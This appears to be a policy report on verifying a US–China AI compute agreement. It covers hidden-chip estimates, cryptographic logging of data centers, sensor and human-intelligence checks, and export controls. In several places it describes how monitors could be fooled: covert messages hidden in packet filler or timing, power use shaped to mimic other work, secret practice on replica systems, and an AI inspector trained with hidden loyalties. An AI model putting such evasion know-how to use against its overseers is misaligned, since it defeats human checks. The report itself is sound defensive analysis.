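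Unlike the cannabis growers, a government might control the power company, and it could give foreign inspectors false records. Inspectors could ask to install their own meters at substations, but these would also show when every factory and army base in the district was busy. Grid data therefore seems best suited to a government looking for private projects on its own territory, which is the study's main focus. The study doesn't cover electricity generated off the grid. Grid data also can't directly identify chips that share a meter with a larger user, so inspectors would have to visit plausible sites. In many of the study's scenarios, the number of visits would be similar to the 30,000 or so workplace safety inspections that the US government makes each year. A large country policing itself could manage that many, but it would be a lot for an international agency.

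People are the most flexible source of evidence. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence as three largely independent ways to look for violations of any kind, including hidden sites, and satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. They say nobody knows how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so human sources become scarcer at about the size where satellites stop being useful.

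Inspectors also have limited time. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* tries to find a hidden project within about two years, because a training run longer than that would make little sense. A rival who started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. The longest run worth starting lasts

T = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + algorithm growth + spending growth)

where each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement. Under a strict agreement, the study assumes improvements of 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives about 740 days. If hardware instead improved 1.37-fold and algorithms threefold each year, as they have recently, the limit would be under nine months, even with no growth in spending. A slower field gives inspectors more time to search, though it also gives the people hiding a project more time to finish.

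### How many chips would be missed

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the kind of monitoring in the institute's draft agreement, but stresses that nobody knows the real number. The researcher expects it to shrink as hidden chips wear out, but has no good estimate of how fast they do.

According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because so many are in enormous data centers. Customer records would lead to most of the chips elsewhere. The scenario assumes a wise American government and a Chinese government that cheats whenever it would benefit, so the remaining 1.5% is meant to be about as much as a determined cheater could keep. Rodriguez and Cox also report that 99% of AI compute is already in large data centers,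 which is close to this estimate.

Taking 1.5% of Koopmanschap and Barten's 20.2 million chips gives about 300,000, which is within the MIRI researcher's range. This match shouldn't reassure anyone much, since both estimates come from people who have designed such agreements and neither is based on a trial. A member of the *AI 2040* team has also described a branch of the scenario in which a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25%, so the 1.5% can't refer to the same total.

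How worrying these numbers are depends on what a hidden stock could do, which is a lot by the standards of late 2026. The table assumes that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed, as in the earlier examples, and work together without losses. Its two run sizes are 10^26 FLOP, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, and 9.4 × 10^26, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
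|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 146 days | 3.8 years |
| 100,000 | 15 days | 4.5 months |
| 300,000 | 5 days | 46 days |
| 500,000 | 3 days | 27 days |

Even the low end of the MIRI researcher's range could train something the size of a good 2026 model in under half a year. The owner would still need the right methods and data, and skilled people (or capable AI systems) to use them. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments before the final run, so the whole process would take longer.

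*AI 2040* nevertheless calculates that a covert project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage by setting off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Its reasoning is that progress depends heavily on compute, and the declared projects would have hundreds of times more. The two results don't conflict, because training a model of today's size is much easier than producing superintelligence. Negotiators might tolerate a few hundred thousand missing chips if they mainly fear that a rival will gain lasting dominance. But that is far too many if they fear an ability that the best models of 2026 already have, and they can't rely on the chip count alone to prevent it.

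### What is it worth to find nothing?

Most searches will find nothing, whether or not there is anything to find. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a covert project. It carries out three checks that would detect such a project 50%, 40% and 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

When every check comes back clean, the chance that a project exists falls to

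(0.2 × 0.21) ÷ (0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

Three mediocre checks have cut the suspicion from 20% to 5%, assuming they never raise a false alarm. This is the main reason to use several kinds of evidence, and it is why Baker and colleagues put so much weight on independence.

Real checks are likely to fail together, because a small site with loyal staff is harder to find by satellite, through the power grid and through informers. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless and half are careful. The three checks would catch 90%, 70% and 50% of careless projects, but each would catch only 10% of careful ones. On average they still catch 50%, 40% and 30%. But the chance that all three miss a project is now 1.5% if it is careless and 73% if it is careful, or 37% on average. After three clean results, the chance of a covert project is 8.5%, and if there is one, it is almost certainly careful.

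In the worst case, the two weaker checks catch only projects that the strongest would have caught anyway. They then add nothing, and the combined chance of a miss is 50%. The government's opinion of its rival matters as well:

| Suspicion before the checks | Independent checks | Careful and careless projects | Weaker checks add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 8.5% | 11.1% |
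| 50% | 17.4% | 27.1% | 33.3% |

An official who starts out thinking there is an even chance the rival is cheating will still have serious doubts after three clean results. Two governments could therefore honestly disagree about whether the same evidence is good enough.

A second clean round of checks a year later would reduce the 5% to 1.1% if the rounds were independent. With the mixture of careful and careless projects, it reduces the 8.5% only to 6.2%, because the careful ones are still about as hard to find.

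This also affects deterrence. In Gan's example of a pause, the chance of timely detection had to exceed 32% to make cheating unattractive. Independent checks would give a 79% chance. But a government that knows it can run a careful project faces only a 27% chance of detection, so it might go ahead.

The best check to add is one that fails for different reasons than the existing checks. Suppose a fourth check would catch 40% of projects overall. If it shared the others' weakness, catching 70% of careless projects and 10% of careful ones, it would lower the remaining suspicion from 8.5% to 7.6%. If it caught 40% of both kinds, it would lower the suspicion to 5.3% and raise the chance of detecting a careful project from 27% to 56%. Production and sales records are the most promising candidate, because a missing shipment leaves the same gap in the records whatever kind of building it went to.

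## Checking declared data centers without exposing their secrets

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are used for. A company could run an undeclared project in the same building as its declared one, and a government could keep all its secret projects at sites its rivals had already inspected. But data center owners have good reasons to keep inspectors away from the machines.

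The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The conflict is worst when outside observation isn't enough and inspectors have to enter buildings where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side.

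Let N be the least access that would satisfy the state doing the checking, and T the most that the other state will tolerate. They can agree only if

N ≤ T

Vaynman's work with Tristan Volpe helps explain why some technologies meet this condition more easily than others. If outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian use, inspectors have to look closely, which raises N. If ordinary industry also uses the technology, a close look exposes trade secrets unrelated to weapons, which lowers T. Daley's placement of AI data centers between missile silos and fermenters follows from this, since silos do well on both counts and biotechnology does badly on both.

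Daley lists what a monitor might ask about inside a data center, including how the owner connects the chips and how busy they are. The answers could show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable work.

Scher and Thiergart recommend data centers used only for AI, and think governments could require them within one or two years. Inspectors would then see less of other people's unrelated private work. They could also learn more from a building's total power use, because no other power-hungry work would add to it. The AI company's own secrets would still be in the building, and protecting them would take further measures.

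### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Suppose a company declares a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s in one data center, which takes about 73 days. A rival government wants to confirm that the company ran what it declared and that the chips did nothing else. Nobody has built a complete system for checking this, but researchers have designed most of the parts.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, gives the fullest outline. It assumes that the company colludes with its own government to cheat, that the foreign verifier wants to steal the company's secrets, and that both sides have the best hackers in the world. The basic idea is to record everything, show the verifier none of it, and check random pieces later.

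The recording could start at the cables that connect the data center to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would intercept every packet of data going in or out. A cheater could smuggle out a message in the arbitrary numbers and filler that packets contain and nobody normally reads, or in the pauses between packets. To prevent this, the device first overwrites the arbitrary numbers and evens out the timing. The new numbers have to be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack the connections, so the two sides generate them together beforehand by a kind of coin flip that neither can rig.

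The device then computes a hash of the packet's contents. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find another file that produces the same string. The company keeps the data and the verifier gets only the hash. This arrangement, called a cryptographic commitment, keeps the record secret from the verifier but makes any later change to it detectable.

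The company also needs to know that the device isn't sending the verifier anything else. An optical splitter, a passive component with no processor, gives the company a copy of everything the verifier receives, so it can recompute the hashes itself. Neither side then has to trust a chip the other made, which matters because no single method of inspecting advanced chips can reliably rule out sabotage by a capable government.

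Hash functions are an old technology and take little computation, but the recording device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly modest parts. Storage could cost more. When a chatbot streams its answer, each token is sent with roughly 200 bytes of overhead, so a site that produced a trillion tokens a day would have to store about 200 terabytes a day for as long as the agreement required.

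A device at the boundary can't detect work that stays inside. The company could still train an undeclared model, and the device is meant only to stop the results from getting out. It makes model weights much harder to sneak out because they are enormous, but a useful new algorithm might fit on a page. Recording the traffic between chips as well would help catch the hidden work itself, but Cankaya and colleagues leave that for a separate design.

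### Committing to the training data

The training data need commitments too. Otherwise a company could wait to see which pieces the verifier wanted to check and then produce innocent substitutes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) sets out a protocol that computes two kinds of value for each sample of training text. A secure hash fixes the whole sample. A second, simpler hash slides along the text and gives a value for every window of L tokens, so the same passage produces the same values wherever it appears. A sample of m tokens has

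m − L + 1

such windows, or 951 for a sample of 1,000 tokens and a window of 50. The sliding hash makes it possible to search for a known passage, while the secure hash helps determine which samples come up for checking later. If the developer could calculate that choice in advance, it could arrange for the bad data never to come up. The protocol therefore mixes into each secure hash a secret that the developer doesn't know, and changes the secret after every commitment.

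### Checking a few records out of billions

Rerunning the whole training run would double its cost, so the verifier challenges the company to produce random records. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges would detect misreporting in 0.1% of the records with 96% confidence. The number of challenges needed is the same for a million records or a trillion. Detecting misreporting in 0.01% of the records with the same confidence takes about 32,000 challenges.

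These odds are good, but 0.1% of this run is still 10^23 FLOP if each record covers the same amount of computation. That is the MIRI draft's entire limit for post-training. Sampling is also bad at finding rare events. If 100 forbidden requests were hidden among a billion honest ones, 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.03% chance of hitting any of them. A hidden training run is much easier to catch because it needs so many steps. Cankaya therefore considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch.

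To check one step of training, a computer loads the model from before the step, feeds in the committed data and compares the result with the next committed version of the model. Honest reruns can give slightly different results, because chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order and round them differently. If the verifier tolerates small differences, a cheater can hide information in them. Developers can force their chips to give identical results every time, and the AI company Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at about 5%.

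### A facility that reports only a verdict

If the verifier did this rerun on its own premises, it would see the code and data. Cankaya proposes sending the selected records to a sealed facility with no network connections instead. Computers made by each side would repeat the check there and compare answers, and the facility would release only a message in a format agreed beforehand, such as "the sampled records match the declaration". The scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues needs a similar facility.

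Neither facility exists. One supporting technology, memory wiping, would erase anything the computers had kept. In a first test by Amodo, provably wiping a rack of AI servers took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped.

A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation followed certain rules and reveals nothing else about it, could replace the facility. Such proofs exist, but they are extremely slow to produce. In a small experiment on tiny models, producing one took over a million times as long as the original computation. Proving only a sample of computations would be more feasible. At that speed, a company that set aside 0.1% of its computing power could prove about one computation in a billion. Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they improve.

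The cryptography is useless if someone runs an extra cable out of the building, so Cankaya's system needs continuous monitoring of the outside perimeter, everyone who enters, and any radio signals or sounds from the servers. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen equipment. The company's weights would stay secret, but foreign sensors and perhaps foreign guards would surround the building.

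Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At 2025 prices the 20,000 chips in the example cost about $625 million, so the limit would be $62.5 million, and ideally $6.25 million. These targets are untested on any working system. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months, which rules out waiting for new chips.

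Someone planning to cheat could gain a worrying advantage by building a replica of the system and practicing on it in secret. But the cheater has to fool every check every time. A single failure could reveal the violation, as long as the parties can tell it from a malfunction.

### Baker's six layers

This system relies mainly on network taps and reruns. Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent ways of checking compliance, each of which could be sufficient alone if fully built.

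| Layer | How it works | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected log of what it runs | Simple versions are common in commercial chips; none is ready for use between rivals | One side may not trust the maker, and owners may have to replace old chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Mostly designs | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
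| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work, and secure computers rerun part of it | The meters exist, but the full method has unsolved problems | An owner may be able to disguise the readings |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to introduce | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to introduce | Some people lie well |
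| National intelligence | Spies, hackers and intercepted signals | Already exists | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Investigators use the sensor layer to estimate from a site's power use how much computation it could have done. They then subtract what the owner declared and ask about the rest. Even a small error in the estimate can hide a lot of computation. Twenty thousand H100s can do about 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so a 5% error could hide 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times the MIRI draft's cap on a training run.

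Power readings can also be misleading about the kind of work a chip is doing. In an informal test, Claude Fable trained a small network on one chip so that a graph of the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. Every calculation was part of genuine training. A developer could presumably also make the power use of a training run look like that of a chatbot answering questions.

Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to evade the layers that monitor chips until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore depend mainly on human witnesses, whose value is hard to estimate. Combining layers helps for the same reasons as in searches for hidden sites, and has the same limits.

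They also warn that verification could be abused. A system for inspecting the world's largest computers would concentrate a lot of information and power in a few hands, especially if the same equipment could switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Three approaches in a US–Chinese paper

On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the need to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It then distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats the three as complementary.

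The approaches differ in where the evidence comes from. Oversight relies on people who examine a company, such as auditors. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the European Union, the United States and China already have domestic laws or initiatives under which oversight bodies conduct audits and developers report on their own systems. The board adds that such self-reporting can't replace checks by outsiders. A rival government is unlikely to see another country's domestic auditors as outsiders.

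In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong expresses considerable confidence in hash commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. Dong argues that cryptography can already show an outside party that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true for a simple record, such as which model ran and when, but far from true for a whole frontier training run if a proof takes a million times as long as the training.

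Infrastructure presumably covers equipment in the data center itself, such as taps, meters and secure chips, and most of the remaining engineering work is on this equipment. Shih and colleagues say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that practical arrangements will require more research and testing, as well as involvement from public authorities and industry. Still, it is encouraging that researchers from both countries agreed on how to divide up the problem.

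### Better monitors are also better spies

Daley warns that better analysis also makes for better spying, so these technologies may not bring the two sides any closer. Better software lowers N, the access a verifier needs, but it also lowers T, the access the other side tolerates. Suppose that, on an imaginary scale, a verifier needs 40 units of access and the other side tolerates 50. If better software reduces these to 25 and 20, agreement becomes impossible because the verifier needs more access than the other side will tolerate.

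The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might do with stored data in five years, using far better systems. It is likely to assume the worst and hand over less, which starts the cycle of doubt and new demands for access that Daley describes.

Daley's example of how politicians use doubt comes from the long argument over a nuclear test ban. It was physically possible to muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but nobody knew how hard this would be in practice. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy and treated any remaining risk as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about each of the many imaginable ways to hide a training run.

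A well-designed system gives clever software very little information to analyze. If the sealed facility issues one yes-or-no verdict a day, even the most powerful software can extract at most 365 bits a year from those verdicts, the equivalent of about 46 letters of text.

Information can leak from more than the verdicts. The number of hashes might show how busy a site is, and a verifier that chooses its questions carefully can learn a surprising amount from yes-or-no answers. Daley notes that even a narrow report reveals more when combined with satellite images, hiring, publications and power use. No agreement can limit what an intelligence agency infers from these other sources.

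Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. A monitoring channel should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to confirm what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. Technicians would test how much information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would work against a hostile government. Cankaya's splitter is a good example of filterability, since it lets the company see every bit that leaves.

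Others are more optimistic about verification as a whole. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no greater than those nuclear negotiators managed successfully. Harack and colleagues found that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware.

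Daley is convincing about the politics. Even with zero-knowledge proofs and splitters, Washington would have to decide how much risk to accept, and senators could still ask for more inspections. But his feedback loop requires that a more capable monitor also get better material to analyze, which a fixed, narrow verdict largely prevents. Governments have also handed over sensitive data when they wanted an agreement enough. START I, for example, required them to exchange recordings of their missile tests. The loop seems more dangerous for an agreement that keeps adding new forms of access than for one that sets the questions at the start.

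### What to build before an agreement

The tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready, which affects what governments can agree to. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, observes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers turn back on. IFP warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

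IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, by a fairly generous count. To change that, its August 2026 report recommends that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models, lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would choose which claims to verify, set deadlines and fund teams. Choosing the claims is urgent because, according to Amodo, some tools work for many rules while others suit only one, so engineers need governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most.

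Researchers also need hardware to practice on. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster tens of millions. IFP wants companies to donate equipment, which the consortium would share among researchers.

The most interesting proposal is a contest in which each team would run real AI work on a small cluster drawing less than a megawatt (fewer than about 770 H100s). The teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their chips, then compete for prizes by cheating without getting caught or by proving that another team had cheated. This would produce actual detection rates, which the field almost entirely lacks. A government with its security at stake might behave differently from a team, but it could probably hide anything a team managed to hide, and more easily.

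IFP would follow this with a pilot data center verifiable from end to end, to show what the parts cost when they work together. It also wants programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation. DARPA has run such a program before, Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban.

IFP's list of tools includes an AI inspector, a model that would read a company's secret records, answer a question such as whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. This could make checks far more flexible than a fixed set of tests. But both sides would have to be sure that nobody had trained hidden loyalties into the inspector, and tests of AI models are still unreliable.

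Any first version of a verification system will have gaps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Daley adds that people working on AI can't wait two decades, as the seismologists did. Daley suggests short cycles of testing, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

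If the program were mostly American, China would want its own experts to attack the equipment before trusting it. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for ways around the pilot data center's checks, and an agency that found a good one might keep it secret for later use. IFP does recommend using the US government's dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and it would let national AI institutes enter the contest.

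## Limiting the spread of chips and models

Checking data centers gets harder as more people own chips and models. Inspectors might watch a few hundred large sites, but they can't watch everyone who downloads a model. Nonproliferation is meant to keep a technology from people who don't have it yet. It puts much weaker limits on those who already do, so it wouldn't by itself stop the United States or China from building dangerous AI.

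| What can spread | Who controls it now | How well that works in late 2026 | What a joint rule would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly the US government, through export licenses | It holds China back but leaks badly | Chinese help in finding smuggled chips |
| Chip-making machines | The United States and a few allies | Fairly well | A count of China's own machines and factories |
| Model weights | The company that trained the model, until it publishes them | Doubtful against spies, and not at all after publication | A shared limit on what anyone may publish |
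| Training methods | Companies, through secrecy | Poorly | A ban on helping forbidden projects |
| Skilled people | Employers and immigration officials | Poorly | The same ban, wherever the person works |

### Chips and the machines that make them

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. It loosened them in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* let officials consider sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Under conditions published in the Federal Register, China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users.

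H200 sales to China started slowly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing the bureau, had pressed staff to approve licenses faster. But in July Kessler said only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

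Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. It gave no reason, but Beijing had been restricting imports to make China less dependent on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in.

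These numbers are hard to reconcile. At about $31,000 a chip, the price in earlier examples, $2.4 billion buys only 77,000 chips. Perhaps nobody had paid for most of the chips in Hong Kong yet, or perhaps one of the figures is wrong. If outsiders can be this unsure about licensed sales of one product, they will find it much harder to estimate how many chips are smuggled.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports accounted for nearly 300,000. To allow for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI guessed that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, a rate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate calculation, based on the number of dealers in China, gave a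 similar total. Trade records also look suspicious. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against using such "remote computing arrangements" to evade the controls, CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026). Exporters also need new licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk of diversion, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule took effect three days later.

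Controls on chip-making machines seem to work better, because few companies make the machines. Epoch AI estimated in November that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. Beijing is unlikely to agree to freeze its chip industry while foreigners can cut off its supply. It might let inspectors count its factories' output in exchange for dependable imports.

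### Weights, methods and people

A company can keep its model weights private, but someone may steal them. RAND, a research organization, rates security on a five-level scale. A company at level three could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but stopping a leading state would take level four or five. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no company had reached level three as of September 2024. Companies have had two years to improve their security since then, but their models have also become more valuable to steal.

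Both governments have reason to want a joint security standard, since a thief could use an American or Chinese model against either of them. But spying is one of the few ways to discover a secret project, so laboratories that keep out Chinese and American intelligence would be safer from theft and harder to monitor.

The US government has tried to control the export of model weights. In January 2025 it announced a license requirement for exporting those of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That May, the next administration began withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models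 were trained with less compute than the threshold, so the rule would not have covered them.

Open-weight models cannot be recalled after release, because anyone can download their weights. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them unmonitored. As of October 2026, the US government had not used its trade blacklist to punish Chinese open-weight developers accused of copying American models' abilities (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Congress was considering a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). An American ban might fail in court, because it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech (Vagle, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026).

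Methods spread through publications, researchers' memories, and models themselves. In October, Anthropic said that others had sent Claude huge numbers of requests in order to train their own models on its answers. Zhou reports that the company's response included preventing users from editing the conversation history.

Researchers can take what they know to a new employer or country, and MIRI worries that even a few could greatly help a state outside its proposed agreement. Its draft would therefore forbid citizens of member states to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. It would also fund safer work for former AI developers, making them more expensive to recruit. The ban on teaching would be drastic for universities, and governments would struggle to define which lectures it covered.

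### How long a ban on releasing one capability would last

The United States and its allies could agree to ban publishing the weights of any model that can break into well-defended networks. If publishers elsewhere kept going, the ban would work only until one of them caught up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of open models in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

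protection left = how far open models trail − time spent testing and agreeing

If testing and a decision took three months, the ban would provide three to four months of protection. That protection would last longer if governments acted when a capability first appeared inside a company. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies almost certainly have much better internal models that they take months to release. Adding Kokotajlo's estimate of three to nine months between a capability's first appearance and its announcement gives a total of 9 to 16 months.

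The gap also depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the leading open models of mid-2026 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. But Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on one benchmark, so a ban on the ability that benchmark tests would have been useless from the start.

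Recruiting only the best publisher wouldn't help much. On AISI's shorter tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 trailed by four months and DeepSeek's V4-Pro by five, so if Z.ai had stopped publishing, the ban might have lasted about a month longer. A rule that covered all Chinese developers would help far more, and Z.ai has shown that restraint is possible. According to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in August and delayed publishing the weights while it worked on safety. Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model by mid-October, so the delay lasted about two months at most.

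CAISI, the US government's center for evaluating AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, so there were still capabilities to restrict. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the attempt to restrict hacking ability to well-meaning users has already failed.

A delay of a few months can help people defending computer networks, because they can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. They would have to be quick, because according to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A short delay helps less against biological weapons, because people can't be made immune as quickly as software can be updated.

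### What would states without frontier AI get?

Most countries can't afford to train a frontier model, so they would give up little at first by promising not to. They might also welcome a rule that stopped their neighbors from training one. But the promise would close off an important industry to them, and they would want something in return.

The nuclear precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got help with nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a similar arrangement for AI with three parts: limits on who gets the technology, rules of use for those who have it, and compensation for everyone else. They think the nuclear treaty worked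 because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy. The United States and the Soviet Union protected states that complied and threatened those that didn't. A country that gives up frontier AI may likewise care more about who will defend it from an AI-assisted attack than about cheap chatbots.

AI's benefits are easier to share than nuclear energy's because a company can run a model for a hospital in Kenya without handing over the weights. MIRI proposes giving members technical help and time on the coalition's computers. But the supplier could cut off access during a dispute, and the safest protection is a local copy, which the limits are meant to prevent. Generous access would also let a state train its own model on the supplied model's outputs.

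The bargain's own members could also weaken it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that companies in the privileged countries will want to sell to excluded ones, and that great powers make exceptions for their allies. The United States decided to allow H200 sales to China after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect nonproliferation to work best if the AI leaders' incentive to take risks levels off, as it did for the superpowers once both could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. If the AI leaders keep racing, limiting their number makes the world only somewhat safer.

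Some states would stay out whatever they were offered. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without them if members control the chip supply, refuse to sell chips to outsiders and ban imports of their AI services. Outsiders would still raise the cost of monitoring, and members could secretly move research there. MIRI cites the treatment of North Korea and Iran as precedents for pressure on holdouts, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. MIRI believes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so by its own reasoning the pressure would have to work on every holdout.

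### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposed in 2024 that countries get access to advanced chips in return for accepting oversight. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards and check each country's compliance. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that did not meet the standards.

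Belfield would build this up in four phases:

1. Chip makers and sellers give every advanced chip an identity number and record each transfer. Reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Each holder signs for the chips it receives, and auditors make random checks. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder is responsible.
3. New chips come with security features, such as a way to verify their location.
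4. Members stop supplying countries that don't meet the agency's standards.

The case of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, shows how the random checks could help. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. If a registry had listed all 136,000 at those sites, an auditor who asked to see ten at random would have had a 99% chance of picking at least one of the missing 50,000. If only 1% were missing, the auditor would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. Checking that many would take an afternoon, but the method works only if the company can't swap the numbers on its chips.

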